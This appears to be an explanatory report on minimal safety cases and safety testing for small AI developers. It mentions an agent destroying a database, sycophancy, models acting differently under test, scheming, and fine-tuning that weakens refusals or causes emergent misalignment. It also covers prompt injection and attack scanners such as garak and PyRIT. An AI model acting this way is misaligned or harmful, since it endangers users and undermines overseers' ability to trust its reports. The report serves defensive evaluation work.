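A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than the reference model if it meets three conditions.

1. The provider, having looked for risks, foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin of error, on up-to-date light tests of both general ability and the abilities relevant to the harm. The provider can disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
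3. The provider knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or protections that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

The provider must add a safety margin for whatever it doesn't know. It must also make the comparison separately for each risk, so a model can be similarly safe for hacking but not for biological weapons. The provider can skip independent outside testing for any risk where its model is similarly safe. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or carry out the parts of the assessment it skipped.

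#### Can a tiny developer meet these conditions?

Learning enough about the reference model is usually the hardest part. A team that rents a model can't see its parameters, and a team that downloads one gets the parameters but rarely the training data or full test results. Model reports go to the AI Office, and the code requires at most a public summary, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risk. Outsiders therefore can't always tell whether a model has completed the process.

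The exemption for older models removes that difficulty but weakens the argument, because a model that was on sale in June 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody ever examined it properly. This may be a reasonable transitional rule for a regulator, but a tiny developer that relies on it has no proper examination to cite. The developer should instead choose a reference model with a published evaluation of the harm in question.

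Comparing test scores is much easier. The team can run both models through the same tests, with the same prompts and tools, in a few days. But it should check the margin of error. If a test has 100 questions and two equally capable models each get about half right, chance alone can easily put their scores ten points apart. Equal scores on such a test could therefore hide a real increase in capability.

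Small increases can also add up. If a developer compares each version only with the one before it and allows a one-point increase each time, the tenth release can score ten points above the original without failing a comparison. The developer should instead compare each version with the model that somebody examined.

Many teams that adapt a model cannot meet the condition on differences, because they adapted it to change how it behaves. The original maker may have relied on refusals that fine-tuning has since weakened. A new setting matters too. A judgement that the original was acceptable as a chatbot whose maker watched for misuse does not cover the same model running unmonitored with access to a company's e-mail.

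A tiny developer will therefore rarely meet the code's requirements exactly. The comparison is most convincing when a team makes a small change to an open-weight model that has a detailed public evaluation, tests both versions, and finds that the changed model scores no higher on tests related to the harm. In most other cases, the comparison works better as one piece of evidence in a larger argument.

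Some developers make a weaker comparison. They argue that their model adds no risk because anyone can already download one at least as dangerous. The European Commission's code accepts this reasoning for one purpose, exempting a model from its rules against theft if the model is less capable than one whose parameters are already public, since a thief would gain little. But the argument addresses only added risk. It doesn't show that the product is safe, because both models could be dangerous.

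### "This product cannot cause this harm in this setting"

The strongest safety claim a tiny developer can defend is usually about its product and depends little on the model's abilities. For example, even an extremely capable model can't delete a file if the software around it has no way to delete files.

If the makers of the dental assistant claim that it cannot change or delete a patient's record, their argument needs three premises.

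- The assistant can reach the clinic's record system only through one account.
- That account can read records but not alter them, and the record system enforces this itself, whatever the model writes.
- No person or other program alters records on the assistant's instructions.

To check the second premise, an engineer can log in with the assistant's account and try every operation that alters a record. There may be twenty, and the record system should reject them all. The engineer doesn't need the model for this test. By contrast, the pharmacist who tried to get the assistant to give a drug dose could try only 2,000 of the countless messages a patient might send.

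A developer can test a safety claim by assuming that an attacker chooses every word the model produces. If the harm still can't happen, the claim doesn't depend on the model's honesty, training or resistance to prompt injection. The claim also still holds if the supplier replaces the rented model with a more powerful one, because the account remains read-only. A claim that the old model was too weak to cause the harm would need new evidence.

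Tiny developers are well placed to make this kind of argument because they wrote the software that connects the model to the world. They control access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users, all of which the European Commission's code lists among the sources of risk, although the code covers models and not products.

Narrow use also helps because it keeps the list of hazards short, but limits on use are harder to enforce than limits on permissions. The safety case can count a login that admits only clinic staff as a real limit, but it should count terms of service that forbid using the product for medical advice only as a request, because customers can ignore them.

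#### What defeats a claim about permissions

The most common defeater is a route to harm that the developer overlooked. Read-only access prevents deletion but not disclosure. If the assistant can read every record and write to any patient, it can send one patient's history to another. The engineers need a separate claim for that harm, and they probably need to change the software so that the assistant receives only the record of the patient it is talking to.

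A human check can also fail. A receptionist who has to approve 300 drafts a day may stop reading them, and then the assistant is in effect sending messages by itself. The safety case should treat approval as a safeguard that sometimes fails, and the team can estimate how often by slipping in a few drafts with deliberate mistakes.

Permissions also tend to grow. Clinics will ask for an assistant that can move appointments, then one that can take payments, and each request is reasonable. After a year the account may have permissions that nobody considered when the engineers wrote the safety case. The main drawback of this kind of claim is that the developer loses sales by refusing such requests.

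Some harms come from words alone, so restricting a model's permissions doesn't prevent them. A companion chatbot can discuss suicide methods without access to any tool. Its makers could restrict it to replies that a person wrote in advance, but few people would want to use it. If the model writes its own replies, the developer can claim only that harm is unlikely because filters and people catch most dangerous replies. A developer can say that a system "cannot" cause a harm only when the software makes that harm impossible, which is why the dental engineers claim only that a dangerous dose is "very unlikely".

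### When no minimal case is possible

For three main kinds of product, a tiny developer can't support any of these claims without far more work than a small safety case allows.

#### Openly released weights with dangerous capabilities

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't recall or correct the copies, or see who uses them. It loses every argument that depends on permissions, a setting or safeguards, because users can run the model without them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also remove a model's guardrails. The developer can then make only an inability argument, which it can't defend for a model with dangerous capabilities. AISI says that releasing such a model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

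Supporters of open release reply that defenders also benefit. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Hugging Face had used an open model to help defend itself during a security breach. A safety researcher quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The benefits to defenders may be large enough to justify some releases, but they don't show that the model is safe, and a team of five is badly placed to decide for everybody else whether those benefits outweigh the harms.

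A team that openly releases a small speech transcription model can honestly claim the model is weak, provided the team tests it as an attacker would use it, with any refusals trained away.

#### Specialised biological models

METR's template excludes models with special training on biological data, and notes that biological design tools may need further tests and protections. The usual tests are of little use for these models because they mostly consist of English questions about laboratory work, and a model that designs proteins may score zero on them and still be dangerous. Comparing such a model with one that has already been evaluated is also difficult, since few evaluations exist. G42's policy, as quoted by METR, states that there is less research on evaluating biological design tools than on evaluating other models.

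Many biological models are harmless, but a model that predicts which wheat varieties resist drought would fail METR's third condition, as would a model that designs viruses. Failing the condition shows that a developer needs expert help and should not be taken as proof that its model is dangerous. The wheat team may need only a short review by a biosecurity specialist, and could then base a narrow safety case on it. A team whose model can design or improve pathogens needs a full examination, and probably controls on who can use the model, before it can make any safety case.

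#### Agents with wide permissions

An agent like OpenClaw can do almost anything on a computer that its user can do. Its makers can't list all the ways it could cause harm, so they can't argue that they have prevented each one. They are left with a trustworthiness argument about a model that another company trained and may change. That argument has to hold even when an attacker plants instructions for the model to read. An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. In March 2026, Fortune reported that an AI agent had destroyed a programmer's entire database.

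Unlike the developer of a dangerous open-weight model, the makers of such an agent can often fix the problem before release by removing permissions. A coding agent can work on a copy of the project, in an isolated environment with no passwords and no connection to the live database, while a person decides which changes to keep. The agent may still write bad code, so its makers need separate evidence that the person's review works. But with these restrictions, they can defend the claim that the agent itself cannot destroy the live data, and an engineer can check that claim in an afternoon.

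## How much can be taken over from the maker of the underlying model?

Most tiny developers build on a model that a far larger company has already tested, but they can reuse very little of that company's safety case today. The large AI companies do not write safety cases for their customers, and a team that fine-tunes a model can undo the behaviour its maker tested.

### What other industries supply with a part

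A component safety case is a safety case that a model's maker supplies, along with the conditions under which it holds, for customers to include in their own safety cases. Makers of industrial sensors, car chips and railway signals have long supplied much the same thing.

They do so because no single company knows enough. The engineer who fits a pressure sensor to a boiler knows what would happen if it failed, but relies on the sensor's maker to know how it can fail. *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), the 61508 Association's guide to the general standard for safety-related electronics, IEC 61508, points out that nobody can call a failure safe or dangerous without knowing the application. A sensor that always reads low might do no harm in a water tank but let a boiler explode.

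IEC 61508 therefore requires a safety manual for every part claimed to comply with it. The manual identifies the exact version, describes the intended uses, and lists the ways the part can fail, with an estimated rate for each. It also sets out the buyer's duties, such as maintenance and extra checks by other equipment. Software doesn't wear out, so its manual focuses on interfaces, operating conditions and the designers' assumptions. The association warns buyers not to rely on certificates, whose figures may describe the best case, and says engineers can predict failure rates only to within an order of magnitude.

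In ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, a "safety element out of context" is a part that its maker develops without a particular vehicle in mind. Intertek's *Exploring safety elements out of context* (2026) lists what comes with such a part, including the assumed conditions of use, an analysis of hazards and failures, and a manual on how to install and test it. According to *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip, whoever builds the chip into a system must verify and fulfil all the assumed conditions.

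Railway suppliers attach similar "safety application conditions" to their products. CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026*, the European standard for signalling electronics, covers both generic products and specific applications. CRR, Ireland's railway regulator, lets a generic product's safety case support a project, but grants acceptance only on a safety case for the specific application.

Even with an ideal component case, the dental engineers would therefore still have to write their own case, though they could skip some measurements. Suppose the maker reported that the model, under stated instructions and in English, named a drug in 1 in 200 replies to patients in pain. If the engineers' filter missed 1 in 100 of the replies that named a drug, about 1 in 20,000 replies to patients in pain would reach the patient with a drug name in it. The engineers would still have to check that the maker's test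 conditions matched those in their clinics, and that the filter's miss rate held for this model's replies.

The structure of an argument is easier to reuse than its content. Lee and colleagues propose safety case modules that work across many systems, but each developer must supply its own claims and evidence.

### The RobotCorp trial

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reuse a real AI safety case as a customer would. Four people worked for twelve weeks on a decision facing RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share a workspace with humans. Its chief executive wanted a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to help write the robots' software. Google DeepMind had published a case arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which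 means covertly pursuing aims that its users do not share. The team tried to use this as a component case and found three obstacles.

- The claim covered only use inside Google. It assumed that Google's own oversight was in place, and a customer who buys the model doesn't get the oversight with it. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the supposed inability argument was really a safeguard argument.
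- The harm threshold was far too high. The case ruled out "severe" harm, which the team took to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp could not accept a loss above $10 million, or a single death, so a $900 million accident would have been compatible with Google DeepMind's claim and ninety times RobotCorp's limit.
- The case had unresolved defeaters. Its own authors had acknowledged some, and an earlier outside review led by Barrett had found more.

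The team then began its own safety case. It narrowed the proposal from general use across the company to a coding agent for product developers. It also planned physical limits on the robots, several layers of checks on the agent's code, and a way to shut the agent down. Nobody had built these controls, so there was no evidence that they worked. By the end, the team was asking only whether RobotCorp should pay for more work on the controls, and no longer whether it should deploy the agent.

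This role-play covered one hazard and was run mainly to test a method for checking what decision-makers understand. Google DeepMind also did not write its case for customers, so the case was not designed for the use in which it failed. But any case that depends on the maker's own staff, or covers only catastrophes, will be just as useless to a company selling to dental clinics.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI companies supply component cases, as other industries do. Each case would state the assumptions behind its claim, the customer's duties, the model's known failures and the ways someone could attack the model, with data on reliability. It would also include capability test results for an identified version, so that customers know how capable an opponent their safeguards must withstand. A true inability case, which makes no assumptions about oversight, would be especially useful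 to customers. The researchers expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable models, but the maker of a small model could still write such a case.

Until component safety cases exist, a tiny developer can cite the maker's published tests as evidence about the unmodified model, if those tests cover the same version and a relevant harm.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Even harmless training data can make those published tests misleading. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models using five harmless datasets. Two contained general instructions with answers, and the others contained programming tasks, school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They trained most versions on 1,600 examples using LoRA, which adds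 a small set of parameters and trains only those. They then gave each version 288 harmful requests and used an AI judge to count how often it complied.

Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. In the seven main models, LoRA training on general instructions or programming tasks caused a rise this large in 54 of 63 runs. Training on mathematics or medical questions did so in 3 of 42 runs, all three with mathematics in the same model. Training all of a model's parameters weakened refusals more. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests, but with 53.5% to 84.4% after full training on instructions or programming tasks.

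A team can't predict the result from its data alone. Cao and colleagues ran LoRA training three times for each combination of model and dataset, changing only the random seed, and compliance typically varied by 5 points and once by 26. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a protective training method, reports that training on mathematics problems alone substantially weakened safety in two models. One was Llama-3.1-8B, which kept its refusals after mathematics training by Cao and colleagues. The details of the training evidently matter too, so a team has to test the exact version it will release, and test again if it retrains, even on the same data.

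*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can also weaken its refusal of harmful ones.

Testing only in English can miss the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's safety. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, much as a business might to build a support assistant. They gave it 291 harmful prompts in each language and scored the answers with an automatic safety filter. The share of Korean answers that the filter flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, with no detectable change in English. The rise was about as large when the training data contained no Korean. Three native speakers from outside the team, who didn't know which version of the model had written each answer, confirmed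 the rise but put it at about 40% to 75% of the size the filter measured.

Medical models that anyone can download show similar losses. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two of them with the Qwen3 models they were built from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. However, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical training made three families of models less safe but consistently made a fourth, UltraMedical, safer.

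Refusal is only one part of safety. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that a medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on all six of the paper's safety measures, including how the model handled contradictory information and whether it treated demographic groups fairly.

#### Repairing the damage

The simplest repair is to mix some refusals into the training data. Nikkumbh and colleagues added five copies of each of 47 refusals from the original model. This reduced the Korean problem more than SafeGrad did, a method that adjusts the training steps to protect refusals, but the model then refused more harmless requests. SafeGrad left the rate of flagged Korean answers 4.4 points above the original model's.

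*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared software library that collects many such repairs and measures a model before and after each one. Some repairs patch the finished model within seconds but need reference models to compare it with. Others replace the fine-tuning itself, so a team can use them only if it still has its training data. Seth and colleagues caution that a higher refusal rate doesn't by itself show that a model is safer, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly.

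Cao and colleagues also found that in all 138 fine-tuned versions, the model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones as well as it had before fine-tuning, except at the last step before the answer began. There the separation shrank, most of all in the versions that complied most. A team that runs its own model could therefore train a simple detector on the original model's internal activity and keep using it after fine-tuning. It should first test the detector on its own users' messages, because the detectors were less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources, even before fine-tuning.

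### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow area starts to misbehave in many unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training models to write insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from weakened refusal, in which a model only becomes more willing to agree to harmful requests it would once have declined.

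Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* calls it robust across model families, sizes and training methods. But according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, and it was concentrated in the largest. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data.

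The known remedies are not dependable either. Earlier studies suggested that a little good training data could quickly reverse the misbehaviour, but most of that recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also cites a study in which three remedies used in production reduced the misbehaviour, but some of it still appeared in response to certain triggers, a few of which were harmless prompts. A team whose test questions did not include a trigger would conclude that the remedy had worked.

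A tiny developer with clean data should worry more about weakened refusals than about emergent misalignment, which researchers usually produce with deliberately bad examples. Bad examples can also get in by accident, through security flaws in code copied from the internet or dangerous advice from health forums. The team should look through its data and include test questions unrelated to its product. If the answers look wrong, it can train a second version on clean examples of the same kind, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* does in its benchmark. This costs little with LoRA, and comparing the two versions shows whether the bad examples or the fine-tuning itself caused the change.

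### What comes with a rented model

A team that rents a model and doesn't fine-tune it avoids these problems. It also benefits from the supplier's protections around the model. Large suppliers generally screen for serious misuse, such as attempts to make weapons, and can close the accounts of people who try. A supplier with thousands of customers may also notice an attack that would look like a single odd message to the dental engineers.

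These protections are hard to use in a safety case because a customer seldom knows how often they fail. Suppliers also design them to enforce their own policies, so a filter that blocks instructions for making nerve gas may have no rule about the wrong dose of ibuprofen. A supplier also cannot tell when the assistant has sent a harmless-looking reply to the wrong patient. The engineers should base their claims on safeguards they control and treat the supplier's filters as extra protection.

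A small developer can't fully separate the model from the supplier's filters in testing. When a pharmacist asks the developer's assistant for a drug dose, a refusal may come from the model or from a filter the supplier has placed in front of it. If the supplier later relaxes the filter, the old test result no longer applies, even though the model is the same.

Silent changes to the model cause the same difficulty. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. Many suppliers let business customers choose a dated version of a model, which should stay the same until the supplier retires it. A developer with a safety case should use one, although the supplier may still change the filters around the model.

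In the RobotCorp case, the claim about checking the agent's code applies to one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can only propose code until it passes the checks again. The dental engineers could adopt a similar rule, with a receptionist approving every message until the new version passes. This rule only covers changes they know about, so they would also have to repeat some of their tests regularly to catch others.

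### Open weights and open-source filters

A downloaded model changes only if the team changes it, so a supplier's update can't invalidate its test results. It comes without a supplier's protections, but the team can partly replace them with an open-source safety filter, usually a second model that labels text as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, applies a policy that the developer writes.

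Nikkumbh and colleagues compared four of these filters with their own labels for 120 answers, 30 in each of four languages. Their target was agreement on at least 24 of the 30 answers in a language. Qwen3Guard exceeded the target in English and Chinese, met it exactly in Korean, and missed it in Swahili. Even with the labellers' own rule as its policy, gpt-oss-safeguard agreed on 26 answers in English but only 22 in Korean. Granite Guardian agreed on 20 in both English and Korean, and PolyGuard on 11 in English and 18 in Korean. With only 30 answers per language, a filter that agrees on 24 could have a true agreement rate from about 63% to 90%.

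Fine-tuning can also make the filter raise more false alarms. Qwen3Guard flagged 5.6% of the original model's Korean answers to harmless prompts, and about 11% after fine-tuning. Many of these prompts sound alarming because they came from a test of needless refusals, so ordinary messages should cause fewer false alarms. But the increase suggests that the filter responds partly to a model's style of answering, so a team should recheck its filter whenever it retrains the model.

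General filters are therefore most useful against the broad kinds of harm their makers had in mind, and should be paired with a narrower check for the product's own hazards. The dental engineers can compare each message with a list of drug names, which is easier to test than a general judgement of whether the message is safe. They should also not use the filter that protects the product to score their tests, because if it misses a dangerous answer, it will let the answer through and then record the test as a success.

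### What carries over

The table assumes that the developer has only the maker's public documents.

| What the developer uses | Can rely on | Must retest | Cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented model, dated version | Published tests of that version, for the harms they cover | Behaviour with the product's own instructions, tools and users; all of it again when the version changes | How often the supplier's filters fail, and whether they have changed |
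| Open-weight model, unchanged | Published tests of the same file, which stays the same | Behaviour in the product, without any filters the maker used in its own tests | Most of the training data, and any flaws it introduced |
| Open-weight model, fine-tuned | The maker's tests, only as a record of the starting point | Refusals in every language users write, and behaviour outside the subject of the training | Whether an untested trigger brings out misbehaviour |
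| Open-source filter | The same filter file giving the same labels, if the settings stay fixed | Missed dangers and false alarms on the product's own messages | How well it resists attackers who download it and practise |

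## Which safety tests can a handful of engineers run?

In about a month, one engineer can test most of what is likely to go wrong in an ordinary AI product, using free tools and roughly $1,000 of model fees. A tiny developer cannot run the most demanding tests of catastrophic risk, such as a trial of whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, but few products need such a trial. Each team has to choose or write tests that match its own product's hazards.

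### Choosing tests in proportion to the risk

EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) applies this principle to the tests a regulator can demand from makers of the most advanced AI models. The article grew out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office. A tiny developer can use the same three criteria to plan its own tests.

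To provide useful information about a risk, a test should address the particular harm, resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in performance and follow sound measurement practice. A hacking test would be unsuitable for the dental assistant, because a model's hacking skill is almost useless for predicting whether a patient will receive a dangerous drug dose.

A test is necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as informative. The burden includes the work of building the test, the cost of running it and any disruption to the business. A test is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh the information it provides. That depends on how dangerous the model seems, how many people it reaches and how large the company is, but Mougan and colleagues would also consider how far a company is responsible for its own constraints.

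They suggest starting with cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions. A model that clearly fails an easy version of a harmful task is unlikely to manage the real one, so the testers can stop. If the model passes or the result is unclear, the testers move on to a more realistic and expensive test, and continue until they are confident enough in their risk estimate.

The same order works for safeguards, except that engineers learn more from a successful attack than from a failed one. If the dental assistant's filter lets through a reply to a plain request for an ibuprofen dose, the engineers should fix the filter before trying cleverer attacks. If the filter blocks the reply, they have learned little and should try misspellings, other languages and long conversations.

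The method has no formula for deciding when to stop. Mougan and colleagues say that weighing information against burden is an open challenge that still requires judgement. The practical benefit for a tiny developer is a reason to drop any test that doesn't address a hazard on the developer's list, or that a less burdensome test could replace.

### Three hacking tests compared

Mougan and colleagues illustrate the method with one danger, a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three public tests.

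The cheapest test is HonestCyberEval (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024), which uses a copy of the web server program Nginx containing 14 deliberately planted flaws. The model receives the code that contains the flaw and the type of crash it should cause, and has to write an input that triggers the crash. It gets up to 15 attempts, with the program's output as feedback. Of the 11 full runs for which the paper lists a cost, nine cost less than $50. The cheapest was about £1 and the most expensive $327.

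*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is more realistic, using 25 real software systems with 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. The model has to find a flaw, exploit one or repair one. Testers can make the search easier by naming the type of flaw or supplying part of the original report, which lets them see where a model gets stuck. The best agents exploited 67.5% of the flaws when given the full report, but found only 12.5% without help. Running all the tasks cost at most $226 to $635, depending on which of the three commercial coding agents was used. The test also requires several servers and databases, and adding a new system or task can take tens of hours.

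The largest of the three, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), uses 1,507 past flaws from 188 projects. Models get a short description of each flaw and the program's code. To succeed, a model must write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. A computer can check this, so nobody has to judge the answers. The full test cost about $3,000 per model with extended reasoning switched off. Wang and colleagues also offer a random subset of 300 flaws, which should cost about $600 at the same rate. The test covers mainly memory errors in C and C++ programs, so it omits many of the flaws found in websites and apps.

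According to Mougan and colleagues, none of the three benchmarks is redundant, because each provides information that the others can't match for the same burden. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first, and BountyBench or CyberGym only if there are signs of higher risk.

#### When the cheap test stops helping

This sequence is most useful for weak models. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, solved 13 of the 14 HonestCyberEval tasks when Ristea and Mavroudis tested it, so a strong model of late 2026 would almost certainly pass. Because the model gets so much help, a pass is only a weak sign of danger, and the team would then have to run the expensive tests.

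Those tests are also becoming less informative. The best CyberGym score in the original paper was 22%. By June 2026, the best score was 83.1% and the best open-weight model scored 68.7%, according to LLM Stats, a website that collects test scores. Epoch AI notes that scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which could have hidden Mythos Preview's large lead in developing attacks. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, argues that a test can stop being informative well before any model scores 100%, partly because some of the remaining failures do not reflect a lack of skill.

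Researchers have responded with harder tests. *ExploitGym* (2026) has 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known flaw into a working attack on an ordinary program, a browser component or the core of the Linux operating system. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) can stay up to date because it can build new tasks directly from flaws that Google's automated bug-finding service discovers.

A tiny developer rarely needs to keep up with these. If it adapts one of the best open-weight models, published scores already show that the model can hack, and its time is better spent limiting what the model can reach. If it has trained a small model of its own, it can run HonestCyberEval for less than the price of a dinner. If the model clearly fails, the result would support an inability argument about hacking.

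#### Failures that mislead

A model can score low for reasons other than inability. In HonestCyberEval, o1-preview refused some tasks that it later solved. In CyberGym, OpenAI's o4-mini often stopped to ask the user for confirmation and solved only about 2% of the tasks. GPT-5 solved 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22% with more. An engineer therefore has to read some failed attempts before counting them as evidence that the model can't do the tasks, and rerun the test if the model refused, stopped early or ran out of time.

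### The shared tools

#### Inspect and its library of ready-made tests

Inspect is AISI's free framework for running tests on language models. It handles the repetitive work of sending prompts, connecting tools, scoring answers and keeping logs. A companion library, Inspect Evals, supplies more than 200 tests, according to Socket's *inspect-ai*, a listing on a software security website.

Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the library, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the notes for a version released on 23 November. An engineer installs the library with one command, then types a line naming a test and a model, and gets back a score and a log of every answer. Inspect works with rented models from the main suppliers and with downloaded ones. The recommended free disk space for running every test is 100 gigabytes. Most tests need only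 half a gigabyte of memory, but a few that run agents in isolated environments need up to 32 gigabytes.

The catalogue in UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* includes several tests that suit small products.

- AgentDojo checks whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent in simulated settings such as an office or a travel booking app.
- AgentHarm checks whether an agent will carry out malicious requests involving fraud, harassment or cybercrime.
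- XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that a model should answer and 200 unsafe ones that most products should refuse, so it catches both kinds of mistake.
- WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a rough measure of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and hacking.

These tests evaluate a model in a fictional setting that someone else designed. An agent that resists every attack in AgentDojo's travel app may still obey an instruction hidden in a dental patient's letter. The team can use the ready-made test to compare models before choosing one, but then has to write its own version for the product.

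Shared tests can also become unavailable. According to the catalogue, the data for MATH, one of the tests in METR's list of thresholds, was taken down because of a copyright complaint. A developer whose safety case depends on a public test should keep a copy of the exact version it used, if the licence allows.

#### Petri and Bloom

Petri tests a model's behaviour in conversations that another model makes up. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that specialises in testing AI, so that others would see the tool's results as neutral. The handover took place in May (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

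The engineer starts with a short description of a situation. An auditor model invents a user, writes the target model's instructions, and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns, simulating any tools the target tries to use. If the target resists, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 kinds of behaviour and cites the messages behind each score. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 ready-made situations. One tests whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode, and the makers of a companion chatbot could run it on their first day.

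A full run takes a few hours and what the documentation calls "a non-trivial API spend". If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, and the auditor and target both reread the whole conversation every turn, each model would read about 79 million tokens over 170 conversations of 30 turns. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the run would cost about $570, most of it for rereading. Long reasoning would increase the cost, while discounts for repeated text would reduce it. A small team can also spend less by running only the situations relevant to its product.

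Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises users to compare runs rather than rely on absolute scores. A deception score of 3 means little by itself, but a rise from 3 to 6 after fine-tuning deserves attention if the judge and scoring rules stayed the same. Users should also discard conversations in which the auditor failed or got stuck, because a weak auditor can make the target look safe.

Models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced measures against this, and version 3 has an add-on called Dish that runs the tests with a product's real instructions and surrounding software. Besides making the tests more realistic, Dish lets a tiny developer test something close to its actual product.

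Bloom measures how often a model shows one particular behaviour. The user describes the behaviour, and Bloom's models work out what to look for, invent scenarios, hold the conversations and score them. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used Bloom to build tests for four behaviours in a few days, and ran them on 16 models. Bloom now works with Petri, and Meridian Labs maintains both.

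Gupta and colleagues tested the validity of these scores in two ways. First, they instructed models to behave in ten odd ways, and Bloom's scores distinguished nine of them from the ordinary versions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. Second, they scored 40 transcripts by hand. The rankings by the best judge model, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with the human ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the team had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying the mistakes of Claude models, and changing the model that held the conversations could change the results a great deal. A tiny developer should repeat the human check on its own transcripts, which would take about seven hours for 40 transcripts at ten minutes each.

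Both tools require sending many harmful requests, and Meridian Labs warns that suppliers may block accounts that send too many. A developer that relies on a single supplier could take its own product offline this way, so it should ask the supplier for permission first and run the tests separately from the live product.

#### Attack scanners and other kits

Two free tools test how a model responds to attacks. Garak, from the chip maker NVIDIA, sends the model a large collection of known attack prompts and reports how many worked. PyRIT, from Microsoft, is a set of components for building new attacks, for example by translating a harmful request or having another model argue for it over several turns. A small team should usually start with garak, and consider PyRIT only if it has a programmer with several days to spare.

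AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chat models on their answers to prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. The first full version, released in December 2024, covered twelve hazard categories. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. The grade helps a team choose an underlying model, but it doesn't measure the effects of the team's own instructions, data and tools.

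Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority designed its starter kit for testing whole applications. The 2025 draft covered made-up answers, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to hostile prompts. These are close to the dental assistant's main hazards, so the kit is a better model for a small company's test plan than a list of benchmarks.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Maintainer | Skill needed |
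|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect Evals | Names of a test and a model | A score and a full log | Generality Labs | Typing commands; some tests need isolated software environments |
| Petri | A description of a situation | Transcripts with scores and reasons | Meridian Labs | Typing commands and reading transcripts critically |
| Bloom | A description of one behaviour | How often the behaviour occurs | Meridian Labs | As for Petri, plus a precise definition of the behaviour |
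| garak | A connection to a model or application | Success rate for each type of attack | NVIDIA | Typing commands |
| PyRIT | A goal for the attack and a target | Attack transcripts and scores | Microsoft | Python programming |
| AILuminate | A chat model | A safety grade | MLCommons | Little, if MLCommons runs the test |
| Singapore's starter kit | An application and its likely risks | Guidance on what to test and how | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Designing test cases |

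### What a small team can test well

A small team does best with safety tests where it can define failure exactly and a program can detect it. The engineers know what their product should never do, and they can change the software to record any attempt to do it.

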